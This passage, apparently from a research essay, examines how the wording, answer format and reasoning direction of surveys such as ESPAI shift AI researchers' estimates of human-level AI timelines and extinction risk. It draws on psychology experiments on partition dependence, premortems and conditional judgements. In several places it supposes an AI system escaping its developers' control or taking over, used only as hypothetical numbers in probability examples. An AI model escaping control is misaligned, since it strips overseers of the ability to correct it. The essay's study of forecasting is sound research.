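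If ESPAI respondents filled in the boxes in the order listed, this carryover would widen the gap from both sides. A researcher who supplies probabilities starts with a low figure for ten years. If they then adjust upwards too little, their figure for 40 years is too low. A researcher who supplies years starts with an early date for 10%, and if they adjust too little, their dates for 50% and 90% are too early. Unlike naive sampling, carryover explains a gap in the middle of the curve. It explains a gap in the first box less well, because there is no earlier answer about the same event. The first answers still differed for surgeons and for publishable mathematical theorems, with 5% against 10% in both cases. Carryover from previous questions might account for this, since each respondent answered the same form of question throughout. But carryover should also have produced the usual gap in 2019,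 when the survey often found the reverse.

### The pull towards an even split

When people know little about a set of possibilities, they tend to treat them as equally likely, so their answers depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, demonstrated it in five studies, some with separate events and some with continuous quantities. In one, business students judged which school would come top of a magazine's next ranking. Some assigned probabilities to five named schools and "none of the above", and their median for Wharton was 30%. Others saw the same names in two groups, Wharton and all other schools, and their median for Wharton was 60%. People who knew more about a subject showed less of the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

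Slight changes in grammar can have a similar effect. People asked for the chance that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day that week tend to think of two outcomes and give answers closer to 50%. People asked for the chance that the hottest day that week will be Sunday tend to think of seven days and give answers closer to one in seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated experiments of this kind with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most of the probability questions, though it was weaker than in the original work, and no consistent support for it in a choice between bets.

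We can work out what this would do to a survey answer. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model the reported probability as a mixture of the person's support for the event and an equal share for every option. In simplified form,

reported probability = w × belief + (1 − w) × 1/n,

where n is the number of options and w is the weight on the person's own belief. Three listed years cut the future into four periods, the last of which is everything after the final year. An even split over the four gives cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%.

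A pull towards an even split fits the results for the narrower milestones surprisingly well. In 2016, ten years was the first listed date, so answers would be pulled towards 25%. The median for a high-school essay was 25%, while the answers given in years implied more than 50%. In 2019, ten years was the last date, so the pull would be towards 75%. This would raise the probabilities for the college essay, folding laundry and Python code above the other group's 50%, and lower those for translation and speech transcription below its 90%. Both happened, but the medians for the essay (85%) and laundry (80%) were above 75%, which an even split alone could not cause. The cue from the range of dates explains only the three increases.

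A pull towards an even split does not explain the answers about HLMI. Suppose a researcher believes that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 50% within 40. Her probabilities for the four periods are then 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%. If a quarter of the weight goes to an even split, her reported chance for 40 years rises from 50% to about 56%, which makes HLMI appear to come sooner. The actual group gave 30%. This is a problem for the explanation because the pull should be strongest where people know least, and researchers surely know less about HLMI than about folding laundry. Supposing that researchers treat each date as a simple yes-or-no question does not help either. The pull would then be towards 50%, which would have raised the 5% for surgeons and left a 50% estimate for HLMI unchanged.

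Some people who answer 50% may mean that they have no idea. The US Health and Retirement Study asks people for their chance of living to 75. In 2006, 23% of those who answered said 50%, and the interviewers then asked what they meant. Only 37% of that group thought that dying before 75 and living past it were equally likely.

The even split and naive sampling may also be parts of one process. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* presents a general model of judgement in which a person draws a limited number of mental samples and combines them with a starting assumption that all the options are equally likely. The fewer the samples, the more that assumption counts. In this model, a researcher who can think of only a few ways HLMI might arrive would give ranges that are too narrow and probabilities that are too even.

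### Living to an age and dying by it

The wording of a question can also determine which evidence comes to mind. Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, using people's forecasts of their own deaths. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which funded the work, half of the respondents gave their chance of living to a certain age and half their chance of dying by it. The two chances should add up to 100%. Across three studies with 2,300 respondents, the answers about living implied a life expectancy between 7.4 and 9.2 years longer than the answers about dying.

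Payne's team explains this with query theory, the idea that people question their memory one query at a time and that the earliest queries influence their answer most. People asked about living to 85 first think of reasons for a long life, such as a grandmother who reached 95, while people asked about dying by 85 first think of illnesses. The effect seems robust, since another team found it in samples of 2,000 people in the Netherlands and in Australia.

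This explanation doesn't transfer directly to ESPAI, because both of ESPAI's forms ask about HLMI arriving and neither asks about it failing to arrive. Explaining the gap this way requires a further assumption, for example that asking for a year presupposes that HLMI will arrive and makes people think of routes to it, while asking for a probability makes them think of obstacles. That assumption would account for the direction of the gap for HLMI, but evidence from life expectancy counts against it.

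*Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life* (Comerford and Robinson, 2017) varied both the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The researchers divided 417 British adults into four groups. Two groups gave their chances of either living to or dying by the ages of 65, 75, 85 and 95, from which the researchers calculated the age at which the chance of being dead reached 50%. The other two completed the sentence "I expect to live to age" or "I expect to die by age". The die-by wording lowered estimated lifespan by about seven years when people gave probabilities, much as Payne had found, but raised it by three years when they gave a single age. A larger survey of British adults confirmed the reversal, with averages of 83.5 years for "die by" and 81.7 for "live to", but the researchers could not explain it.

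The "die by" wording is closer to "HLMI will exist by", since both ask whether an event will have happened. With that wording, people who gave probabilities implied a death nine years earlier than people who named an age, which is the opposite of the ESPAI gap. With the "live to" wording, the two kinds of answer hardly differed. The comparison is loose, because naming an expected age differs slightly from naming the age at which a probability reaches 50%. Still, the die-by result is evidence against a general rule that people put events later when they supply probabilities.

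For AI catastrophe, the wording may matter more than the form. Surveys usually ask for the chance that humanity will be extinct by some year, but they could ask for the chance that it will survive until then. If people estimate the risk of extinction the way they estimate their own risk of death, the survival question would produce lower estimates of the risk. None of these experiments tested this, and the result may not carry over, because people have far more evidence about how long their relatives lived than about how species like ours die out.

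Errors in reporting could have a large effect even if both questions bring the same evidence to mind. Comerford and Robinson point out that someone whose reported probabilities are always five points too high will give incompatible answers to opposite questions. If this person believes extinction by 2100 is 5% likely, they will put the chance of extinction at 10% but the chance of survival at 100%, which implies no risk. Rounding has a similar effect. Of the 21 people under 65 in the British experiment who claimed to be certain of reaching that age, 18 gave a 100% chance of living to it and only three gave a 0% chance of dying by it. People seem more willing to round survival up to 100% than to round death down to zero, and rounding up could easily remove a 5% risk from their answers.

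### An experiment to separate the explanations

No single candidate explanation accounts for both the HLMI gap and the reversal in 2019, so several probably contribute. The populations experiment could help separate their effects. One group of AI researchers would give the years by which they expect HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% probability. Each member of a second group would see one of those years, without learning its source, and estimate the probability of HLMI by then. Every date would then come from another researcher's forecast instead of the survey team.

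The second group's median answers would be 10%, 50% and 90% if all the researchers were coherent, and they should also be so if the gap is due only to the years that ESPAI lists. If the median for the 50% dates were again nearer to 30%, the cause would have to be something people do when they name a year or judge one. The explanations could be tested one at a time with further random groups.

| Change to the questions | Explanation under test | Result if it is right |
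|---|---|---|
| Ask about past inventions with known dates, in both forms | Naive sampling | Answers in years are too narrow, while answers in probabilities are nearly calibrated |
| List 10, 40 and 60 years, or 10, 40 and 200 | Cue from the range of dates | 40 years gets a higher probability in the shorter list |
| List 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40 | Even split | 20 years gets a higher probability in the first list, where the pull is towards 67% and not 33% |
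| Put the boxes in descending order | Carryover from earlier answers | The gap shrinks or reverses |
| Offer "never" beside every request for a year | Pressure to name a date | Answers in years move later |
| Ask for the chance that HLMI exists by a year, or that it still does not | Evidence brought to mind by the wording | The first question implies an earlier arrival |

The two lists in the second row have 40 years in the same position, so an even split would give the same result for both. The two lists in the third row start and end at the same dates, so their ranges give respondents the same cue. For the last row, some respondents should write down their thoughts before answering, because an effect that appears only in the number could also come from rounding.

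The 2023 survey had enough respondents to form ten groups of more than 270 people. Two of those groups could answer a question about catastrophe itself. One would estimate the chance that humanity is extinct by 2100, and the other the chance that it survives until then.

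## Reasoning forward from today and backward from the outcome

A survey can also influence how people think before they give an estimate. Suppose two groups of AI researchers prepare in opposite ways to answer the same final question: how likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100?

The forward group starts with today's AI systems. These researchers ask what AI will be able to do in a few years if progress continues, who will use it, and how much control those users will hand over. Then they ask whether anyone would notice a system pursuing the wrong goals in time to correct it. Each question has several possible answers, so the path keeps branching. The researchers follow the branches they can think of and estimate the probability of the ones that end in extinction.

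The backward group imagines that it is 2100 and AI has made humanity extinct. These researchers explain what killed the last people, how AI became able to do it, and why nobody stopped it. They work backward until they reach a decision that someone could make this year. Then they set this scenario aside and estimate how likely extinction really is.

That last step is a leap, because explaining an extinction only shows which causes are likely if it happens. The rules of probability do connect the two directions. With C for the catastrophe and H for a related event, as before, both directions must give the same probability that the two happen together:

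P(H) × P(C|H) = P(C) × P(H|C).

The invented expert's answers satisfy this equation. But suppose she had answered 80% instead of 40% to the backward question, which asks how likely it is that an extinction, if it happened, followed a lack of regulation or slowdown. Combined with her other two answers, this would imply a 25% chance of extinction (0.25 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8), not the 50% she gave. Someone can therefore give three answers that each sound reasonable but together contradict their overall estimate.

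Psychologists have run many experiments on the direction of reasoning, though none of those below concerned AI. They use "backward" for several different activities, which affects which findings we can apply to AI catastrophe.

### Explaining a failure that has not happened

The best-known claim for backward reasoning comes from project management. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a meeting held before a project begins. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down reasons for the failure and takes turns reading them out. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. The method relies on prospective hindsight, or imagining that a future event has already occurred. Klein reports that a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly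 identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%."

*The premortem*, by Collins, points out that in a study by Mitchell and her co-authors, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might occur. The study did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the figure is not evidence that prospective hindsight makes people's reasons or forecasts more accurate.

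People gave longer explanations, with more specific episodes, when the researchers presented the event as certain. Whether the event was set in the past or the future made less difference. If this holds for AI, asking "AI will certainly cause extinction by 2100, so how does it happen?" should work about as well as asking people to look back from 2100.

Collins summarises two later trials of the premortem itself. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who assumed the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons, or only cons. They also regained the most confidence after thinking of solutions. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams, 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a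 torpedo. A panel of senior faculty judged the results. Teams that held a premortem found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at identifying severe problems that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise.

The torpedo trial is better evidence than the 1989 study is that assuming a failure has happened helps people find good reasons for it. Neither study tested whether people's probabilities became more accurate. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and whether AI researchers are overconfident about survival is the question in dispute.

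A premortem may also distort how people explain a failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that people who did a premortem became less overconfident, but blamed their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. AI developers might likewise blame an imagined catastrophe on their competitors or on governments. They could then give a sensible overall probability of catastrophe but misjudge its causes.

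### Planning back from a deadline

People usually expect to finish tasks sooner than they do, partly because they imagine a smooth series of steps from start to finish. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) tested whether planning in reverse would help. It randomly assigned people to plan a task from the last step to the first, from the first step to the last, or in no stated order. Everyone then predicted when they would finish. The table shows how long before the deadline each group expected to finish, on average.

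| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No stated order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imagined date | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing an imagined term paper | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| A real project of their own | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| A real project of their own | 187 online workers | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

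Backward planners expected to finish later in all four experiments, with a modest pooled effect of 0.39 standard deviations. They did not expect to spend more hours on the task, so they must have allowed more time for other things, such as interruptions and late starts. The forward group and the group with no stated order never differed significantly in when they expected to finish, which suggests that people plan forward unless told otherwise.

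It is less clear why backward planning had this effect. Backward planners anticipated more obstacles in the two experiments with imagined tasks, but not in the two with real projects. The paper's pooled analysis reports an overall effect on obstacles, but it lists almost the same effect for the fourth experiment as for the first (0.431 and 0.432), even though the fourth found no significant difference. The pooled figure therefore appears to rest on a copying error. Anchoring may also have contributed, since backward planners begin at the deadline and their predictions may stay too close to it. Wiese and colleagues doubt that anchoring is the whole explanation, because the planners worked through every step before making a prediction.

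The fourth experiment also followed up on the projects, and 125 people had finished theirs.

| Group | Expected to finish before the deadline by | Finished before the deadline by |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | 2.8 days | 2.6 days |
| Forward | 3.9 days | 2.0 days |
| No stated order | 3.0 days | 1.8 days |

Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning eliminated the optimistic bias. But among those who finished, people given no stated order predicted nearly the same finishing times as the backward planners, and their predictions were less accurate mainly because they finished later. That difference in finishing times was not statistically significant, so it and much of the gain in accuracy may have been due to chance. There is much better evidence that backward planning leads people to predict later finishing times than that it makes their predictions more accurate.

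These planners worked backward from success, while a premortem works backward from failure, but both methods made people less optimistic. Working backward could make AI researchers more or less pessimistic, depending on the outcome they start from. A researcher who starts from an AI takeover might notice how many things an AI system would have to do first, and predict a later takeover. A researcher who starts from a safe 2100 might notice how many safeguards have to be ready in time, and become more worried. In the planning experiments, people predicted when they would finish, not whether they would, so the results are more relevant to the date of a catastrophe than to its probability.

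### Picturing the future period first

Ebert, Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Forecasting and Backcasting*, studied a milder change of direction, reversing the order in which people consider the same two things. For example, someone might want to predict how they will feel on their birthday if their team loses today. They can start with the loss and ask how the feeling will change by the birthday (forecasting), or start with the birthday and ask what difference the loss would make (backcasting). Both orders use the same information, so they should lead to the same prediction.

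In the first of four experiments, 99 students predicted how happy they would be one or two weeks after winning $1,000 for car expenses. On a scale from 1 to 9, backcasters averaged 7.7 and forecasters 6.9. A second experiment, with another 99 students, added a $1,000 repair bill. Backcasters expected to be happier than forecasters did after the win (7.3 against 6.8) and less happy after the bill (4.5 against 5.2). In two further experiments about exam results, with 239 and 181 students, backcasters again made more extreme predictions overall. In the larger of these, however, backcasters and forecasters gave almost the same answer about a bad result (5.1 and 5.2).

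Backcasters seem to have thought more about the event. When the students in the first experiment listed their thoughts, 26 backcasters and 13 forecasters had thought only about the prize. In the last experiment, backcasters' predictions depended on how extreme the exam result was (better or worse than expected, or the best or worst in the class), but forecasters' predictions did not. Backcasters also paid more attention to the future period. They expected to be happier on a Saturday than on a Monday, while forecasters expected no difference. Both groups expected feelings to fade by a similar amount over time.

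The last experiment included people given no guidance about direction, and their predictions resembled those of the backcasters. Wiese and colleagues found the opposite for planning, where unguided people behaved like forward planners. So we can't assume that AI researchers reason forward or backward when they answer an ordinary survey question.

Ebert and colleagues did not measure how people later felt, so they could not tell which order was more accurate. Their experiments were about the size of an event's effect, not its probability. If the result also holds for AI, people who first picture life in 2050 and then add powerful AI would expect AI to change that life more than people who start with the arrival of AI would. The first group might also find an outcome as extreme as extinction easier to believe, but nobody has tested this.

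### How an explanation changes a probability

People tend to think an event is more likely after they have explained how it could happen. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. They then judged that event more likely, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. Explaining an event makes one route to it vivid and easy to recall, while routes to other outcomes stay vague.

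This biases a backward exercise towards whichever outcome it starts from. Explaining an extinction should raise a researcher's estimate of extinction, and explaining how humanity survived should lower it. Both changes can reflect better thinking only if the first researcher's estimate started too low and the second's started too high.

In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) ran three experiments in which participants explained either one hypothetical outcome or more than one. Explaining a second plausible outcome reduced the bias, even when it was not the opposite of the first. Considering any plausible alternative seems to prompt people to think of others. For AI, that alternative could be a future in which everything goes well, or one in which AI weakens governments but kills nobody.

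Asking for more explanations of an outcome can make it seem less likely. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either three or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before an exam or just after they learned their grades. The effect on the students' judgements depended on both what the thoughts were and how easily they came to mind. Three ways to fail are easy to think of, so failure seems likely, but someone who struggles to think of 12 may conclude that failure is unlikely. An interviewer who asks for a dozen routes to extinction could therefore get a lower estimate than one who asks for three.

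### From cause to effect and from effect to cause

Backward reasoning may nevertheless have an advantage if people are better at it. Clarke and Blake, in *The Inverse Forecast Effect*, tested this with 128 students and descriptions of real fights in British pubs, each a series of four to six events. Students working forward saw the first event and rated the likelihood of five possible next events, one of which had really happened. They then learned which one it was and moved on to the next step. Students working backward started with the last event and rated possible preceding events in the same way. To keep the task fair, two of the false options were written to fit the preceding event and two to fit the following one.

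A score of zero meant that a student rated the true event no higher than the false ones on average. Students working backward averaged 2.05, while those working forward averaged −0.33, so they could not pick out the true event. In a second experiment, 80 students did the same task with events from four people's life stories. Students working backward were again more accurate overall, although the direction made no significant difference for one of the four stories.

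Clarke and Blake are unsure why. People may have more practice at explaining events than at predicting them, or descriptions may become more specific as a story goes on, so that the last event contains more clues than the first. Conversation may be another reason. Olson, writing for Dartmouth College, reports on a more recent study of how people infer unseen events, which found that people know more about their past than their future and pass this imbalance on to others.

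Researchers who reason backward from AI extinction have none of these advantages. They start from an imagined ending with almost no detail, whereas the students started from one that had really happened. Nobody can give them the correct answer after each step, as the students were given.

A cause that usually produces an effect may still account for few cases of it. In Clarke and Blake's example, a shot in the head commonly leads to death, but most deaths have other causes. Psychologists call reasoning from cause to effect predictive and reasoning from effect to cause diagnostic, and people make different mistakes in each.

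When people reason from a cause to its effect, they tend to forget other causes that could produce the same effect. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman showed this in 2010 with medical professionals who reasoned about mental illness and students who reasoned about everyday matters. Both groups neglected alternative causes when they judged how likely an effect was given one cause, but considered them when they judged how likely the cause was given the effect. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a related mistake by managers, who gave little probability to causes that had been removed from a list.

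Suppose, for example, that an AI system escapes its developers' control, and that this has a 10% chance of causing extinction. Suppose also that other uses of AI, such as designing a pandemic, have an independent 5% chance of causing extinction in the same future. The total probability of extinction, given the escape, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. An expert who reasons forward from the escape and overlooks the other causes will answer 10%, which is too low. The error would be larger if the other causes were more dangerous.

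Diagnostic reasoning can also mislead people into confusing a common cause with a dangerous one. Suppose that private companies have a 90% chance of building the first superhuman AI, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if they do, while a secret military project has a 10% chance of building it, with a 30% risk. Most catastrophes would then begin in private companies (9 of the 12 percentage points, or 75%). Someone working backward from a catastrophe would be right that a company probably caused it, but it wouldn't follow that leaving the work to the military would be safer, because the risk would be three times as high if the military built the AI.

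People sometimes reason forward and sometimes backward. *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (Sharp and Eldar, 2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,299 participants. According to *Why people predict backward or forward*, a post about the research, participants learned which emojis tended to lead to which others, then chose the starting points most likely to lead to a reward. They mostly reasoned backward when there were more possible endings than starting points, and forward when there were more starting points than endings. In both cases, they chose the direction that needed fewer predictions. For the same reason, a maze with many dead ends and one exit is easier to solve from the exit.

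AI has one present and a vast number of possible futures, so people asked about a specific catastrophe may reason backward from it without being told to. This is efficient, but the kind of backward prediction in Sharp and Eldar's model is sensitive to how often each starting point occurs, which is the confusion in the example of the companies and the military. Their participants also had many trials to learn the connections, while nobody has had any with AI extinction.

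### Experts on the Cuban missile crisis

*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), by Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow, is the closest evidence on experts and catastrophe. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The experts judged when some kind of peaceful ending had become inevitable, when all the more violent endings had become impossible, and how likely each kind of ending had been at earlier points.

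The crisis had to end in either peace or war, so at any moment the probabilities of the two should add up to 100%. Even experts on the crisis gave answers that added up to more than that, especially when they considered each kind of violent ending separately. For example, an expert might put the chance of peace on a given day at 80%, then give separate routes to war probabilities that add up to 35%.

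The experts used different knowledge to answer the two questions. When asked about peace, they could look for the forces that had led to the known ending. The question about war made them look for ways events could have turned out differently, and they then gave war a higher probability than their first answer allowed. At least one of the answers must have been too high, but it's impossible to tell which from their sum.

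An AI researcher could easily do the same. They might be 95% confident that humanity will still exist in 2100, because societies have usually coped with new technology, and then put more than 5% on extinction by then after working through several ways it could happen. The parallel is imperfect because the experts knew that the crisis had ended peacefully, and knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. Nobody knows how AI will turn out, so hindsight can't inflate confidence in survival.

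### What direction would do to estimates of AI catastrophe

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to reason either forward to an AI catastrophe or backward from one and then compared their probability estimates. Experiments in other fields suggest several effects, which do not all shift estimates in the same direction.

| Mechanism | Likely effect of starting from extinction |
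|---|---|
| Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier | Higher estimate |
| Treating an event as certain produces more reasons for it | Higher estimate, unless the reasons are hard to find |
| Predictive reasoning neglects other causes | Higher estimate than the forward group's, which would be too low |
| Picturing the future period first makes an event's effect seem larger | Possibly a higher estimate |
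| Planning backward reveals more delays | Later date, and perhaps a lower estimate for a given year |
| Diagnostic reasoning confuses common causes with dangerous ones | Wrong conclusions about causes, with no clear effect on the total |

On balance, people who have just explained an imagined extinction would probably give higher estimates than people who have reasoned forward. The evidence for the first mechanism is the most direct, because those experiments measured changes in probability estimates. The size of its effect on estimates about AI is unknown. Many AI researchers have already read or argued about detailed stories of AI takeover, so one more may not change their estimates much.

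Comparing only two groups would also leave the cause unclear, because the backward group would both start from a different point and be told to explain a particular outcome. A third group could work backward from a 2100 in which humanity has survived. If explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely, this group should give a lower estimate of extinction than the forward group. If working backward mainly helps people notice what could go wrong on the way, as the planning experiments suggest, its estimate should be higher.

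## Asking about catastrophe with and without a condition

The 2023 ESPAI survey, reported by Grace and colleagues, asked respondents to estimate the risk of catastrophe both with and without a condition. In the conditional question, all respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three unconditional questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and differed only in the cause or time limit they specified.

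| Question | What happens | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 5% |
| Control | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 10% |
| 100-year | Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% |
| Long-run | If HLMI exists, its overall impact is extremely bad | 2,704 | 9.0% | not given | 5% |

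The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

### A narrower event that seemed likelier

If humanity dies out because it can't control AI, AI advances have caused its extinction. But AI could also cause extinction without any loss of control, for example if a group used an obedient system to design a pandemic. The control question therefore covers only some of the futures that the general question covers, so someone whose estimates are coherent can't give it a higher probability. Yet its mean estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher, and its median was twice as high.

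Different people answered the two questions, so the control question might have gone to more worried researchers by luck. The standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers were spread, let us check this. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

The gap is 2.7 times that size. If the two questions had the same mean, a gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%, but only 311 people answered the two questions and that gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The lower mean of the 100-year question would be coherent, but the evidence for that difference is weaker, and it could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

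Naming a cause may have made the outcome seem more likely, just as explaining an outcome does. Some respondents may also have read the control question as conditional. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that humans lose control of AI, and a 25% chance that this would lead to extinction. Her answer should be 10%, but if she takes the loss of control as given, she will answer 25%. If one respondent in five made a mistake of that size, the mean would rise by 3 points.

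### The lower estimate for a world with HLMI

The mean answer to the long-run question is 7.2 points lower than the mean answer to the general question, a gap far too large to be due to chance. A conditional estimate can coherently be lower than an unconditional one, but by the law of total probability, some respondents would then have to think that AI catastrophe is more likely if HLMI never exists than if it does.

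If C is the catastrophe and H is HLMI existing at some point, then P(C) is the sum of P(C and H) and P(C and not H). P(C and H) can't be higher than P(C|H), which averages 9%. So at least 7.2 of the 16.2 percentage points in P(C), or 44% of the total risk, would have to come from futures in which machines never surpass human workers at every task.

Some researchers may well believe this. Less capable AI could cause extinction before anyone builds HLMI. In the same survey, 73% of respondents thought the risk that AI might help dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. But the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, so it would be surprising if they thought nearly half the danger lay in futures without it.

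Respondents may have taken the questions to be about different events. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace acknowledges that it isn't clear which "extremely bad outcomes" respondents imagine, and that some wrote about risks other than extinction. Someone might expect humans to lose power permanently to machines that treat them well. That would count as a catastrophe in the general question, but the same person could call HLMI's overall impact good, which would help explain the gap. But "extremely bad" could also include outcomes that involve neither extinction nor disempowerment, which would make the long-run estimate higher.

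The answer format may also matter. The general question has one box, and someone with no idea can write 50% in it. The long-run question has five boxes that must add up to 100%, so someone who split the total equally would put only 20% on the worst outcome. Having five boxes should lower the highest answers most, which fits the results. Only one respondent in ten put 25% or more on an extremely bad outcome, while at least a quarter of those who answered the general question gave about 19% or more.

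Neither explanation accounts for the change between the surveys. In 2022, when the wording was nearly identical, the mean was 14% for the long-run question and 15.7% for the general one, a gap that could be due to chance. A year later the general mean had hardly moved, but the long-run mean had fallen to 9%. The 2023 survey added questions about AI risks and put the general question at the end, so people may have had more dangers in mind when they reached it, but this is only a guess. The team has published its anonymised data, and because the same people answered the long-run question and one of the others, anyone can check how many gave inconsistent answers.

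### The dispute over assuming HLMI

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that some of them required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support alarming conclusions, and he doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey team had not specified how AI would cause extinction or what the AI could do.

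Grace replies in the FAQ that all four questions had medians of 5% or 10%, so the finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk doesn't depend on the wording of any one question. It also doesn't depend on people with a special interest in the subject, since the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

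The results support Grace's side of the dispute over assuming HLMI. The general question doesn't assume HLMI and still has a median of 5%, while the question that does assume it has the lowest mean. Respondents to the long-run question could also express hope, and their median for an extremely good outcome was 10%. Grace and colleagues report that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Making the question more specific, as van Erven wanted, might not lower the estimates either, since the control question, the only one to name a mechanism, had the highest mean.

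The agreement between medians is weaker evidence than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while the answers above it change a great deal. The four means range from 9% to 19.4%, and the share of respondents who gave 10% or more ranges from 38% to 51%. Grace also argues that a 5% risk from a narrower event, or within a shorter period, implies at least a 5% risk overall. That holds if respondents' answers are coherent, but the control question suggests that these weren't. Although the results are good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, they give little support to any particular number. Grace lists inconsistency across wordings among the survey's main weaknesses.

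Dietterich's objection applies to anyone who quotes the long-run answer without saying that it assumes HLMI is developed. If a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance of being developed, and a 10% chance of being extremely bad if it is, HLMI adds only 5 percentage points to their unconditional estimate of an extremely bad outcome.

Another doubt is whether people who answer 5% just mean "very unlikely". The FAQ discusses an experiment in which college graduates saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving the risk of extinction in the same form. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace answers that someone who thought the risk was one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably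 come across other small risks, gave similar or slightly higher estimates.

### How a condition can be misread

Respondents can misunderstand a condition in several ways, and each has a different effect on the numbers.

Experts may take a conditional question as a hint that the condition is likely. The invented expert thinks there is a 25% chance that nobody regulates or slows AI down. Her estimate of eventual extinction is 80% in that case and 40% otherwise, or 50% overall. Suppose an interviewer first asks her to assume the condition, and she infers from the question that it must be about 50% likely. Her unconditional estimate then rises to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%, or 60%, although she has learned nothing about AI.

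Respondents may also confuse a condition with an intervention. A conditional probability treats the condition as evidence. If we learned that governments had halted AI development, we would suspect that something had frightened them. What would happen if we made governments halt it is a different question, because our decision would not be evidence of how dangerous AI is. In the following invented example, a halt always cuts the risk of catastrophe in half.

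| | Chance of this situation | Chance of a halt | Risk without a halt | Risk with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious AI accident happens | 20% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| No serious accident happens | 80% | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |

Most halts in this example follow an accident, so the conditional risk is about 16% if there is a halt and 8% if there isn't. Imposing a halt whatever happened would make the risk 6%, compared with 12% if we prevented one. Someone who took the conditional figures as the effects of a policy would therefore wrongly conclude that halts are dangerous. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but only the first belongs in the formula for total probability. It gives an unconditional risk of 9.5%, while the second would wrongly give 11%.

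Finally, people may estimate the chance that the condition and the catastrophe both happen. The invented expert estimates an 80% risk of eventual extinction if there is no regulation or slowdown, but the probability that both happen is 20%. An analyst who mistook one for the other would be wrong by a factor of four.

The incoherence would remain even if ESPAI's long-run answers were low because researchers who doubt that HLMI will ever exist gave the probability that it exists and turns out extremely badly, and put the remainder under a neutral impact. If 9% is the probability of both things happening, the other 7.2 points of the general estimate must still come from futures without HLMI.

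### Experiments on conditional judgements

By definition, P(C|H) is the probability that C and H both happen divided by the probability of H. A survey team could ask for the conditional probability directly, or ask for the other two probabilities and divide. The two methods produced very different results in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009).

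In their first experiment, 45 students saw sets of 20 coloured shapes. Each set appeared four times, for one second and in a new arrangement each time, so that nobody could count the shapes. The students then estimated probabilities that the researchers knew, such as the probability that a random shape was red, that it was a red square, and that it was a square assuming it was red. They gave these answers on separate viewings, apparently without noticing that the sets repeated.

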